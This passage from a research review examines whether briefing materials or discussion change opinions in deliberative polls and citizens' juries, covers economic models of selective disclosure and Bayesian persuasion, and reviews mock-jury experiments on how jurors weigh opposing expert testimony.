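Such averages can hide changes of opinion. If the papers had made half their readers more favourable to water charges and the other half less favourable by the same amount, the average would have stayed the same. O'Malley and colleagues therefore measured how far each person had moved in either direction. The participants moved further than the readers on seven of eight questions, but the difference was significant on only two, the sale of state assets and university fees. These two questions provide the best evidence that discussion mattered, and on both of them the two expert advocates at the session agreed with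 each other.

There is also no record of whether the 101 people read their papers. The researchers think they probably did, since they had agreed to receive them and to be interviewed a second time. Attendance was also not randomly assigned, and the 101 were less interested in politics from the start than those who attended.

*Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation* (Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) randomly assigned constituents of two US senators to consider immigration reform in one of three ways. Some discussed the issue in moderated online text chats. Others worked through the same videos and trade-offs alone, on a website that made them wait before moving on so that they would engage with the material. The rest had access to the same material but could skip it. The analysis covers 402 people.

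Compared with people who could skip the material, those who worked through it alone scored 5 percentage points higher on questions about whether they had learned something or changed their minds, and those who discussed it scored 9 points higher. The solitary group gained more on a factual quiz, 7 points against 4, but that difference could easily have been due to chance. Working through the material alone therefore seems to produce a fair part of what people experience as a change of mind, and discussion seems to add to it. The study did not compare policy positions before and after, so it is unclear which group's opinions moved further. The groups also differed despite random assignment, because people had to turn up at a set time for the chats, and the researchers used statistical weights to correct for this.

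### Five explanations that failed

One might instead look for the cause by asking which participants changed most. Sanders (2012), in *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment*, tried this with Europolis, a deliberative poll that brought 348 EU citizens to the outskirts of Brussels for three days in May 2009. They received briefing materials in advance, discussed immigration and climate change in small groups, and questioned experts and politicians. Compared with a control group of 729, they became more favourable to immigration and readier to put action on climate change ahead of economic growth. The effects were modest, at just under 0.4 points on scales from 0 to 10. Sanders considered five explanations:

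- People who give up a weekend for a deliberative poll may simply be readier to change their minds.
- They may have learned more facts.
- They may have had good discussions in their small groups.
- They may have moved towards the average opinion of their group.
- They may have found the arguments of experts, politicians, other participants or the written materials especially clarifying.

To test the first, he reweighted the participants to resemble the control group in gender, education and interest in politics. The effect of taking part remained on seven of the eight attitudes he examined. To test the others, he checked whether, for example, people who had learned more or rated the experts more highly had also changed more. Almost none of these relationships held across issues. By his count, the models contained 72 possible effects, of which three or four should look significant by chance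 alone. Four looked significant, including one in the wrong direction.

This is weaker evidence about the briefing's effect than it may appear, because Sanders's models explain why some participants changed more than others, and everyone at Europolis was exposed to much the same materials and speakers. If the experts had moved every participant by half a point, those who rated the experts highly would have moved no further than the rest, and the models would have shown no effect from the experts. The ratings also record what participants believed had clarified their thinking, which may not be what changed it.

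In Europolis, more than half of the shift between recruitment and the end of the event had already happened when participants arrived, on all four measures of attitudes to immigration and climate change. Advance reading may explain some of that, but Europe was in the middle of an election campaign, and Sanders had no survey of the control group from the same moment. Participants also became more favourable to the EU, which was not a subject of the poll. Sanders suggests that friendly contact with people from other member states may have caused this. If he is right, attending such an event can change opinions in ways that have little to do with the content of the briefing.

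### Which arguments go with larger shifts

*Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) analysed a 2021 deliberative poll involving 38 American colleges and universities. In 116 online groups, 617 people discussed political, climate and economic reforms. A language model rated 6,232 statements from these discussions on whether they supported the proposal, how well they were justified, and how new they were to the group.

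Groups that voiced more support for a proposal moved further towards it. Each extra point of voiced support, on a scale from 0 (opposed) to 2 (in favour), was associated with a shift of 1.6 points on a 0-to-10 opinion scale. Among people who had said nothing on that proposal, the shift was 1.2 points. The link was stronger where statements were better justified, with the 1.6-point shift rising to about 2.1 when justification was one point above average on a five-point scale. The novelty of the statements made no detectable difference.

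The study does not establish that good reasons persuade people while new information does not. The model scored justification by whether a statement included "examples or anecdotes", a test that a misleading story would also pass. The Scottish jurors responded strongly to anecdotes too. The study is also correlational, and Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have changed their minds while reading the briefing materials and then said so in the discussion. In that case, the groups that voiced the most support would show the largest shifts even if the discussion had persuaded nobody.

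Random seating gives better evidence that talk itself persuades. *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization* (Esterling, Fung and Lee, 2019) uses data from 19 American town halls that randomly assigned 2,793 participants to small tables. According to Thompson and colleagues, arguments at the table influenced people's opinions, most of all when participants thought the discussion was well informed. That study did not try to separate the effect of the information from the effect of the talk either.

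### Why the studies disagree

Much of the conflict between findings comes from how researchers classify live experts. The studies of juries in Queensland and Scotland counted the experts as information, while those in New Haven and Ireland counted questioning them as part of the deliberation.

| Case | Live experts counted as | Where most of the change appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Queensland jury | Information | Information phase |
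| Scottish juries | Information | Testimony day |
| New Haven, revenue sharing | Deliberation | Sessions at the event |
| New Haven, airport | Deliberation | Probably before the event |
| Irish assembly | Deliberation | Among those who attended |

In four of the five rows, opinions changed most where people met experts in person, whatever the researchers called that stage. Written material did little by itself in Ireland, on revenue sharing in New Haven, or during the Scottish break. This suggests that hearing and questioning experts live caused much of the change, perhaps helped by the conversation around it. None of these studies tested this directly by having one group hear and question the experts without talking among themselves.

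The airport is not the only issue that does not fit this pattern. *Deliberativt demokrati og den nationale folkehøring om euroen* (Andersen and Hansen, 2002) describes a national deliberative poll in 2000, for which 364 Danes met to discuss whether to adopt the euro. According to O'Malley and colleagues, opinions changed more between recruitment and the weekend than during the weekend, although the poll had no control group and the surveys used different methods. At Europolis, too, much of the change came early. All these issues were already in the news, so an invitation to discuss them may have led people to pay attention to arguments they were already encountering. Revenue sharing was different because hardly anyone in New Haven was talking about it.

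Familiarity cannot be the whole explanation, because taxes and spending cuts were familiar issues in Ireland in 2011, yet the people who received only papers did not change their opinions. Unlike the Danes, they had no meeting to prepare for, so Goodin and Niemeyer's account would predict this result. Perhaps reading changes people's opinions when the issue is familiar and they expect to discuss it. That fits every case here, but with so few cases and three candidate factors, several other combinations would fit as well.

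Sample size explains less, although it is a good reason to distrust the details of a 12-person jury's results. Survey answers also shift without any briefing or discussion. In a 2022 poll across 32 countries, Goyal and colleagues ranked respondents from least to most supportive in two successive surveys and compared the rankings. A score of 1 means the order was the same, and 0 means the two orders were unrelated. The typical score was 0.30 for people who had received no briefing and joined no discussion, and 0.25 for those who had deliberated. Much of the change in order within any jury would therefore happen without a briefing. But chance is a poor explanation for the gap on revenue sharing in New Haven or the 42-point swing on state assets in Ireland.

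### What a different briefing would have done

Even if a study could perfectly separate the effects of briefing and discussion, it would not show how much the choice of briefing steers the result. Moderators in a deliberative poll try to make sure that the small groups consider all the arguments in the booklet, so the booklet partly determines what the groups discuss. Even if discussion accounted for every change of opinion in a poll, a different booklet might have led the groups to discuss different arguments and reach a different result.

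None of these studies randomly assigned comparable groups to different briefings. The Scottish study came closest, by accident, because two of Coldstream's five witnesses were different from those in the other towns. Thompson and colleagues think the substitution made no great difference. But Coldstream also had different jurors and no wind farm nearby, so nobody can separate the effect of the witnesses from the effect of the town. The Irish study can't show whether adding a third expert who disagreed with the other two would have kept opposition to selling state assets well below 91%.

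Farrar and colleagues list the effect of balanced information among the questions their experiment left open, and they explain why organisers hesitate to test it. If participants have substantially different experiences, fewer of them receive what the organisers consider the best version, and the poll's estimate of informed public opinion rests on a smaller sample. This drawback matters in an official consultation. It would matter less in a research project like the Scottish one, where no decision depended on the outcome. Using two booklets that the same advisory group had approved as accurate and balanced would also reduce it, because neither half of the participants would get a version known to be worse.

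## How a selection of true facts can mislead

Two booklets can both be accurate and still contain different facts. Economists have studied how much this matters, using models in which one party holds evidence, wants a particular verdict, and can leave things out but cannot lie. Early results showed that, under certain assumptions, this party gains nothing by leaving things out. Much of the later work is about how those assumptions fail, and several of them usually fail in a briefing for lay judges.

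### Why silence can count as bad news

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) models a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. He can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can demand a demonstration. The better the buyer thinks the product is, the more she buys and the larger his commission.

Suppose the data are a safety grade from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), with each grade equally likely, and the buyer knows that the salesman has it. If he says nothing, she might at first expect a 3. But then any salesman with a 4 or a 5 would show it. Silence now means 3 or lower, which averages 2, so a salesman with a 3 does better to show his grade too. That leaves grades 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so a salesman with a 2 also shows his. Only a salesman with a 1 stays silent. Economists call this *unravelling*. A buyer who follows the reasoning takes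 silence to mean a 1, so she learns the grade every time.

Milgrom proves the general result with a shorter argument. The salesman can always show everything, so he never has to accept an estimate of the product lower than the full data would justify. A rational buyer's estimates are also right on average, so if none is too low, none can be too high.

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a decision-maker may not need competition between informants if she reasons strategically, knows which facts are relevant, and knows what each party wants. At the nuclear consultation, such a person would have noticed that the handout lacked the Sustainable Development Commission's estimate and assumed that the estimate was unflattering. To do so, she would have needed to know that the commission might have produced an estimate.

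### How the result fails

Milgrom acknowledges that his buyer can verify even a statement like "I have reported everything I know", so she can always tell when the salesman is concealing something. He suggested studying a version in which nobody can verify how many pieces of data there are, but left it to others.

Now suppose that half of all salesmen never had the product graded and cannot prove it, so a silent salesman may simply have no grade to report. Salesmen with a 1 or a 2 keep quiet, and the buyer, who cannot tell them from the ungraded ones, reasonably expects a grade of about 2.6 from anyone who is silent. A salesman with a 3 still speaks, since 3 is better than 2.6, and the unravelling stops there. Without making any mistake, the buyer takes the worst product on the market for one slightly below average.

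This is a small version of a model that Ronald Dye published in 1985. Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, reviews it along with several others and finds that in all of them full disclosure fails when the receiver doesn't know how much evidence the sender has and the sender cannot prove there is no more. Jiang's example is a hedge fund that trades privately before it admits outside investors, who do not know when the trading began. The manager can drop the early months and show only the record since then. However long that record is, the full one may be longer, so investors always remain somewhat suspicious.

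In Jiang's model, fund managers sometimes include early losses that they could have left out, but this apparent candour doesn't change what investors think of the fund. Jiang also describes an earlier model, by Wioletta Dziuda, in which some senders are honest and a strategic sender reports some unfavourable evidence to appear honest too. A briefing that includes a few weaknesses in its own case may therefore still be selective.

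Disclosure can also take money or time. According to *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), *unravelling* is still possible if this burden is small enough that disclosing never leaves anyone worse off than being taken for the worst case. A strict limit on how much the judge can take in is more damaging, because then nobody can show everything.

People can protect themselves from selective disclosure only if they are suspicious enough of what is left out. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a simple disclosure game in the laboratory. Senders showed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they had not seen, at least without repeated feedback. A citizens' jury usually decides a single question with no answer key, so it gets no such feedback.

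### Choosing what to investigate

In these models, the evidence already exists and somebody hides part of it. A persuader can also influence what evidence will exist by choosing which tests to run. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed in *Bayesian Persuasion* that this can sway even a judge who sees every result and updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires.

In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the truth. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers both errors equally bad, so she convicts if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both initially think there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses what investigation to run (whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, what to ask an expert witness) and must by law report the full outcome.

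Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With a conclusive one, she convicts the guilty 30%. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always incriminates a guilty defendant and also incriminates an innocent one with probability 3/7. Among 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The probability that an incriminated defendant is guilty is then

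0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5,

which is just enough. The judge convicts 60 people out of 100, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to secure convictions.

The judge reaches the right verdict in 70 cases, convicting 30 guilty defendants and acquitting 40 innocent ones. She would have been right just as often if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence. The method works because she acquits by default. The prosecutor loses nothing by fully clearing 40 defendants, since the judge would have acquitted them anyway, and doing so makes the other 60 look more likely to be guilty.

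Real persuaders can rarely be so exact. The prosecutor has to know the judge's prior belief and her threshold for conviction, and needs an investigation with precisely the right error rate. If the judge required a 51% probability of guilt, she would acquit everyone. But a weaker version of the problem could arise in a public consultation, where the commissioning body often decides which effects of a policy analysts will estimate. It could publish every estimate and still have steered the result through that choice. Kamenica and Gentzkow apply the model to lobbying groups that fund studies.

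### Competing persuaders

Suppose the defence lawyer can commission investigations too. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) starts from the fact that a party can add to what the others reveal but cannot take any of it away. The judge is about to convict all 60 incriminated defendants, so the defence has nothing to lose from a further test that might clear some of them. If she were instead about to acquit people she thought might be guilty, the prosecutor would have nothing to lose from another test. One of the lawyers therefore stands to gain from giving her more information until she is certain.

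In a zero-sum contest like this one, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the two economists prove that the truth comes out in every equilibrium in which the parties do not randomise. In their proof, each party can choose any investigation, including one designed around the opponent's. Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, found that most zero-sum contests still end with the truth fully revealed when the parties must investigate independently, like rival lobbyists who each commission a report. If there are only two possible states of the world, such as guilty and innocent, the truth is fully revealed as long as the parties are not indifferent to what the judge learns.

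The result fails if the parties can choose only from a very limited set of investigations. Ravindran and Cui show that competition can then reduce the judge's information. A version of the result still holds, though, if each party has only one kind of study but can repeat it as often as it likes. In the final version of their paper, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) call the effect of competition "ambiguous in general", because it depends on which investigations each party can run.

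Milgrom and Roberts reach a similarly conditional answer for evidence that already exists. If the judge is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition between informants is not generally enough, because both may prefer to leave the same thing out. At the Irish assembly, for example, the two expert advocates agreed about selling state assets, so neither had much reason to volunteer the case for a sale. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can make up for what the judge lacks. Any false belief she holds then leaves one party worse off than the truth would, and that party can correct her if it knows the truth, can prove it and has room to present it.

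Another remedy, letting each side question the other about what it left out, can make decisions worse without appropriate safeguards. Fluet and Lanzi find this in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, which models two opposed parties who gather evidence and choose what to show a court. The cross-examiner tries to persuade the court that the opponent withheld something relevant.

### Three studies out of ten

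A briefing usually has limited room. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only *k* of the *N* pieces of data, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the *k* most favourable.

Ten studies of a product exist. Each finds harm with probability 0.2 if the product is safe and 0.6 if it is harmful, and the judge starts by thinking the two equally likely. A briefer who wants a verdict of "safe" shows three studies, none of which found harm. A naive judge, who treats them as random draws, calculates

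P(safe) = 0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.4³) ≈ 0.89.

An informed judge knows that the briefer picked the three from ten. She therefore asks how likely it is that at least three of the ten found no harm. If the product is safe, this is almost certain. If it is harmful, the probability is still 83%. Her estimate is

P(safe) = 1.00 / (1.00 + 0.83) ≈ 0.55,

hardly different from where she started.

The right answer depends heavily on how many studies there were. If the three were the only ones, it would be 0.89. If the briefer had picked them from five, it would be 0.75, and from twenty, 0.50. A judge who does not know how many studies there were cannot tell whether she has strong evidence or none.

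In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) tested how people cope with selectively presented evidence. A sender could show a receiver up to one or up to three signals about a hidden number, depending on the version of the game. The pool contained either no more signals than the sender could show, or 10, or 50. Receivers tried to guess the number, while senders wanted the guess to be high. Receivers became more sceptical of the same signals as the pool grew, so they understood that the sender was selecting, but they still guessed too high in every version. Their errors were about as large when senders left a slot empty as when senders filled it with a picked signal, but picking was far more common and so caused more of the total error.

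A minority of the senders were more scrupulous than the theory predicts. They showed their best signals when the number was high but refrained when it was low, apparently because they did not want to deceive anyone. Farina and colleagues told the receivers the size of the pool so that any remaining error could not come from a wrong guess about how much evidence there was. Lay judges seldom have this information and might well do worse.

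Now suppose an opponent who has seen the same ten studies shows three that found harm. The naive judge multiplies the probabilities for all six studies and puts the chance that the product is safe at about 0.23. The informed judge calculates the chance that the ten include at least three of each kind, which is 32% if the product is safe and 82% if it is harmful, so she puts safety at about 0.28. The judges are now 5 percentage points apart, down from 34 before the opponent appeared. Opposition has removed most of the advantage of knowing about the selection, much as Milgrom and Roberts's result would suggest.

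Both judges can still be wrong. A safe product would lead to this same display about 32% of the time, and both judges would then lean clearly towards "harmful". In most of those cases exactly three of the ten studies found harm, and anyone who saw all ten would put the probability that the product is safe at 0.83. The briefer has four more studies that favour the product and would show them if allowed, but can show only three. Because of this limit, the proofs that opposed parties reveal the truth do not apply here.

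The judges' estimates also diverge again when the opponent has too few studies to present. Suppose the opponent can produce only two studies that found harm. The naive judge weighs three studies that found no harm against two that did, and puts the probability of safety at 0.47, because a finding of harm is stronger evidence than a finding of no harm. The informed judge reasons that the opponent would have shown a third if there were one, so the other eight studies must have found no harm, and she puts the probability at 0.97. Having an opponent only partly makes up for not knowing how the parties chose the evidence, and in some cases makes up for little of it.

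The table gives each judge's accuracy over all possible results of the ten studies, assuming that safe and harmful products are equally common, each side shows up to three studies that favour it, and the judge picks the more likely answer.

| What the judge sees | Naive judge | Informed judge |
|---|---|---|
| Studies from the briefer who argues for safety | 50% | 58% |
| Studies from both sides | 69% | 83% |
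| All ten studies | 91% | 91% |

Adding the opponent helps both judges a great deal, but it helps the informed judge more. The example also assumes conditions that favor debate: both sides know every study, the studies are equally good, and neither side can misrepresent one.

### What the judge needs to know

Three studies that found no harm can justify very different conclusions about a product. If someone drew them at random, the probability that the product is safe is 0.89, however many other studies exist. If a supporter of the product picked them from twenty, they are almost no evidence of safety. If an opponent had to present three of ten studies and these were the most damaging, then none of the ten found harm, and the probability of safety is above 0.99. To interpret the studies, a judge needs to know how many there were, who picked them and by what rule.

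Organisers could supply some of this by asking each witness how many studies they had considered and why they chose the ones they cited, or by having somebody without a stake summarise all of them. In the Scottish juries, few witnesses linked to any references at all. Forcing experts to be less selective looks less promising. Farina and colleagues point out that making senders use all their slots does little when the pool of evidence is large, because they can fill the slots with favourable evidence. A ban on selection would be hard to enforce, and the indirect remedies the paper discusses might backfire.

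For many public questions, organisers cannot tell participants what share of the relevant considerations the handouts cover, because nobody can list them all. One can count the studies of a chemical, but not every consideration that bears on whether Britain should build nuclear power stations. In AI debate experiments where debaters choose excerpts from a story or cells of an image, the researchers have the whole story or image, so they can work out what the judge did not see.

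## Opposing experts in court experiments

The proofs that opposed parties bring out the truth assume that the judge can recognise a proof. Jurors may not be able to do this when two scientists contradict each other. Hans (2025), in *Juries Judging Science*, recalls that the American judge Learned Hand saw the difficulty in 1901. A court calls an expert because jurors lack the knowledge to decide a technical question, so it is unclear how they can decide between two experts.

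Psychologists study this with mock trials, in which people acting as jurors read, hear or watch a case that the researchers wrote. The researchers can add an opposing expert, or a flaw in the first expert's research, for a randomly chosen half of the participants, which would be hard to do in a real citizens' jury.

### Advocates and the balance of evidence

In the early 1970s, John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and Allan Lind at the University of North Carolina tested some of lawyers' claims for adversary trials, in which each side presents its own case. Damaska's *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* describes their 1972 experiment. Students acting as judges had to decide whether a man who fought back in a tavern brawl had used unlawful force. They heard 50 facts, 25 pointing each way. For some judges, one student read the prosecution's facts and another read the defence's, while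 for others a single student read all 50. The researchers had led half of the judges to expect a guilty defendant. These biased judges convicted more often when one person read everything, but unbiased judges decided much the same either way. The difference was greatest partway through, when the biased judges had heard only the incriminating facts from the single reader. Perhaps seeing a defence advocate waiting to speak kept the biased judges who had two readers from making up their minds.

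In 1975 Damaska, a comparative lawyer, objected that the experiment did not show which procedure finds the truth. The judges had to accept all 50 facts, so they never had to decide whom to believe. The case also had no known correct answer, so judges who followed their bias may have been right. He proposed filming a staged crime, using people who had watched the film as witnesses, and checking the judges' findings against the film.

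The same group later studied the advocates. In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (1973), Lind, Thibaut and Walker had 104 first-year law students act as lawyers in a similar case. The students bought facts from the experimenter, at a price that rose with each purchase, and then chose which ones to pass on. Half were partisans, whose pay depended partly on winning. The others were told to help the judge decide fairly and accurately. The researchers arranged for 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts each student found to favour that student's side.

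Partisans searched harder than neutral lawyers only when the facts were against them. When only 25% of the facts were in their favour, they bought about 26 facts on average, against about 20 for neutral lawyers. They then passed on almost nothing that hurt their client, while neutral lawyers passed on roughly the mix they had found.

Together, these habits made lopsided cases look more even. When two partisan lawyers drew on facts that split 25–75, the one with the weaker case bought 27.5 facts on average, about 7 of them helpful, and the one with the stronger case bought 17, about 13 of them helpful. Each presented mainly the helpful facts, so a judge would have seen roughly 7 against 13. The researchers measured the actual split at about 36–64. When both lawyers were neutral, the split stayed at 25–75.

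Lind and colleagues saw some merit in the losing side's extra work, because it corrects for bad luck if the first facts to turn up are unrepresentative. If those facts are representative, however, the extra work makes the stronger case look weaker than it is. Pairs of partisan lawyers presented no more distinct facts in total than pairs of neutral lawyers. When a partisan faced a neutral lawyer, the facts presented favoured the partisan's side 60–40, although the underlying facts were evenly balanced. A citizens' jury that hears a company's representative and then a neutral academic is in a similar position. But neither lawyer in the experiment saw what the other presented, so they could not rebut each other, and no judge gave a verdict on the result.

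Taking a side can also change an expert's assessment. UVA Health's *Bias in the Courtroom* describes a study in which 118 forensic experts received training. Those who returned later all assessed the same four files on sexually violent offenders. Half believed they were working for the prosecution and half for the defence, and their risk scores tended to favour their own side. Jurors will therefore sometimes be wrong to take disagreement between experts as a sign that the question is open.

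### Telling sensitivity from scepticism

If an opposing expert makes jurors trust the first expert less, that is useful when the first expert's research is flawed and harmful when it is sound. Psychologists call it *sensitivity* when jurors mark down flawed testimony more than sound testimony, and *scepticism* when they mark down both alike. To tell the two apart, an experiment has to randomly vary both whether the first expert's research is sound and whether an opposing expert appears. The table shows both patterns using invented trust ratings out of 100.

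| | Sound research | Flawed research | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opposing expert | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Opposing expert, jurors become sceptical | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Opposing expert, jurors become sensitive | 70 | 40 | 30 |

An opposing expert succeeds by widening the gap between jurors' trust in sound research and their trust in flawed research, however far average trust falls. A study that used only flawed research couldn't measure that gap. Its results would show trust falling by 20 or 30 points in both cases, and researchers might count both as successes.

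Early research on single experts suggested that scepticism was a more common effect than greater sensitivity. *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* describes a review of 12 studies from before 1995 on experts who testify about the conditions in which eyewitnesses make mistakes. In 10 of the studies, the expert made jurors more sceptical of eyewitnesses. Eight of the studies also allowed a test of sensitivity, and only two found an increase.

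The US Supreme Court was more hopeful in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). It made trial judges responsible for keeping unreliable science out of court, and argued that cross-examination, opposing evidence and careful instructions would protect jurors from any that got in. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, the psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera reviews three decades of research testing this, including her own. In her experiments, the quality of a study did not affect whether judges admitted it, and jurors overlooked flaws such as a missing control group. Almost all the lawyers (95%) said they would ask the court to exclude the expert, whether the research was good or bad, and they questioned the validity of a good study as often as that of a flawed one. If lawyers challenge good and bad research alike, the fact that they object doesn't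 help jurors tell which is which.

Lora Levett and Kovera tested opposing experts in 2008 with a design that could separate the two effects. Mock jurors read a trial transcript in which the defence called an expert whose research was either sound or flawed. The prosecution called nobody, an expert who gave standard opposing testimony, or one who addressed the defence expert's methods. Both kinds of opposing expert made jurors sceptical of all the expert testimony and led to more guilty verdicts, whether or not the defence's research was sound.

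Levett (2005), in *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, had already found the same in studies that included a sexual harassment trial and a murder trial. Her attempts to improve the opposing testimony were inconclusive. According to Kovera, an opposing expert leads jurors to question whether other scientists accept the research, and they then doubt both experts. She reports one exception, from a 2015 experiment with her colleague Jones. The opposing expert used a visual demonstration to take jurors through the study's flaws and show why they undermined its conclusion, which made jurors more sensitive to the study's quality.

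### Which rebuttals change verdicts

Opposing experts can change verdicts a great deal. In *Battling to a draw*, Mitchell and Garrett (2021) presented a mock robbery case to 1,716 adults eligible for jury service. A summary by CSAFE, the forensic statistics centre that funded the work, gives the share who voted to convict (*Battling to a Draw*, 2025).

| Fingerprint testimony | Voted to convict |
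|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| Prosecution expert only | 76% |
| Prosecution expert, and a defence expert on the general risk of error | 58% |
| Prosecution expert, and a defence expert who found the print too poor to compare | 38% |
| Prosecution expert, and a defence expert who ruled out the defendant | 32% |

The prosecution's fingerprint expert raised the conviction rate by 52 percentage points. A general warning about errors removed about a third of that increase, and a defence expert who ruled out the defendant removed most of it. Even with that defence expert, more jurors convicted than when there was no fingerprint testimony. Jurors who were especially worried about acquitting a guilty person were less likely to side with the defence expert, except when that expert ruled out the defendant.

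These results do not show that the jurors were sensitive to the quality of testimony, because the experiment did not compare sound and flawed prosecution testimony. The most effective rebuttals were the hardest for jurors to check. A juror can follow an explanation of why examiners make mistakes, but would need training to tell which of two examiners had compared a print correctly. A defence expert who was wrong about the print would presumably have been just as persuasive.

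Garrett, Gutierrez and Scurich (2024), in *The Impact of Defense Experts on Juror Perceptions of Firearms Examination Testimony*, studied responses to testimony from examiners who link bullets to a particular gun. Most participants convicted when nobody challenged the examiner, and significantly fewer did so when the defence called an expert. Participants who heard this expert also considered firearms examination less reliable in general. This could be the scepticism that Levett and Kovera found, or a reasonable response to valid criticism of the whole field.

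Cross-examination by the other side's lawyer costs less than hiring an expert, but its effects are less consistent. Garrett, Scurich and Crozier's *Mock Jurors' Evaluation of Firearm Examiner Testimony* (2020) found that cross-examination affected neither jurors' perceptions nor their verdicts. Shooter, Scanlon and Cooper's *Juror Certainty about Firearm Evidence* (2025), an experiment with 114 participants, found that it made jurors less certain of the evidence, and that further questions from the expert's own side did not restore their certainty.

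Kovera's review suggests that cross-examination helps jurors recognise some types of flaw more than others. A scientifically informed cross-examination helped them recognise that a study lacked a control group, but not that a study measured the wrong thing or that a psychological test gave unreliable results. A missing control group may be easier for a lawyer to explain.

### Judging the expert instead of the evidence

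Jurors who cannot follow an expert's argument may judge the expert instead. *Individual versus group decision making* (Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene, 2017) summarises earlier experiments in which jurors who heard complex, technical language were less likely to notice flaws in the research and more likely to rely on the expert's credentials, fee and record of testifying.

*The Message or the Messenger* (Gittings, Giffin and Salerno, 2025) complicates this, reporting that the few studies of complex language do not consistently favour simpler testimony. In the paper's own three experiments, 1,853 mock jurors evaluated an expert on touch DNA. The expert's education, gender and hands-on contact with the evidence had no consistent influence on verdicts. Only jurors' satisfaction with the explanation consistently predicted how expert they thought the witness was and, through that, their verdicts.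 Relying on satisfaction seems better than relying on degrees, but Gittings and colleagues point out that people know whether an explanation satisfies them even when they cannot tell whether it is correct.

Arrogance reduces an expert's persuasiveness more than friendliness increases it. Younan and Martire (2021), in *Likeability and Expert Persuasion*, asked 456 people to sentence a convicted murderer after a psychologist had predicted further violence. In the stronger version, the psychologist was a specialist with a record of accurate assessments who had interviewed the man for 15 hours, while in the weaker version, the psychologist had no relevant experience and had interviewed him for 30 minutes. Participants found the stronger testimony more persuasive, but they rated an arrogant expert lower whatever the quality of the evidence. They found an arrogant expert with good evidence about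 as persuasive as a likeable one with poor evidence. A friendly expert had no advantage over one in a neutral transcript. Likeability also did not significantly predict the sentence, so jurors' ratings of an expert are an imperfect guide to their decisions.

Nicholas Schweitzer, a researcher at Arizona State University, found a similar discrepancy in the first of three experiments on forensic testimony, which Martin and Moore (2018) summarise in *Study of Juror Judgments*. Mock jurors watched a videotaped trial and then deliberated. The examiner's experience appeared to influence them more than whether scientists had validated the method, but the examiner's experience did not seem to affect the verdict. In the third experiment, the examiner conceded that the analysis might contain errors, which made bite-mark evidence less convincing but fingerprint analysis more credible. Schweitzer suspected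 that jurors already trusted fingerprints more. Admitting a weakness may therefore reassure jurors who already trust the method and put off those who don't.

Even jurors who recognise good research may not act on it. In *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues (2026) showed people short criminal cases with summaries of research that pointed towards the suspect's innocence. Laypeople considered large studies more reliable than small ones, but only participants with doctorates distinguished a single study from a replication or a meta-analysis, which combines many studies. None of these signs of quality changed either group's judgements of guilt. Participants read brief summaries with no opposing expert and no discussion, so the result may not carry over to a trial.

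### Deliberation, instructions and training

Salerno and colleagues tested whether discussion helps jurors judge opposing experts, using 192 students in 32 juries. In the case the students heard, the plaintiff blamed his colon cancer on chemicals at work. One side's expert presented a sound rat study, and the other side's presented a flawed one with no control group. The researchers varied which side had the sound study and counted a verdict as accurate if it agreed with that study. For every jury, lawyers attacked both experts' credentials, fees and history of testifying. For half of the juries, the cross-examination also exposed the flaws in the weaker study.

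Among jurors who had heard about the flaws, both experts' credibility started at about 4.5 on a six-point scale. After deliberation, it had risen to 5.1 for the sound expert and fallen to 3.5 for the flawed one, so jurors had become more sensitive to the quality of the evidence rather than more sceptical of experts in general. Among jurors who had heard only the personal attacks, the gap widened less, and those less inclined to think hard tended to become less accurate. Salerno and colleagues conclude that deliberation helped only when the cross-examination had exposed the flaws. The raw averages support this less clearly, since accuracy rose by about 1.2 points on a 22-point scale in both conditions.

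Only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the accurate verdict. Juries were more likely to reach it when the jurors who favoured it talked more about the experts' credentials and fees, relative to the research. The two experts had similar credentials and fees, so these arguments didn't show whose study was better, and jurors on the wrong side could presumably have used them too. Deliberation can also draw attention to evidence that individuals neglect. In Schweitzer's second experiment, the possibility of evidence favouring the defendant had little influence at first but mattered as much as the examiner's experience by the end of the discussion.

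LaBat, Goldfarb and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Juror Assessments of Forensic Testimony and Its Effects on Decision-Making*, tried training jurors in advance. FIU News' *Juries that don't understand forensic science can send innocent people to prison* describes their video, which runs roughly four and a half minutes and covers fingerprints, footwear marks and tyre marks. Mock jurors who had not seen it rated good and poor testimony about equally. Those who had gave the poor testimony lower ratings, apparently without becoming sceptical of experts in general. Special jury instructions had no effect, and neither method changed verdicts.

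### When an opponent should help

In Salerno's experiment, lawyers criticised only the flawed study. No jury heard a lawyer make a plausible but mistaken criticism of the sound one, although the lawyers in Kovera's study would readily have tried. A judge in any contest between experts has to cope with both valid and mistaken criticism.

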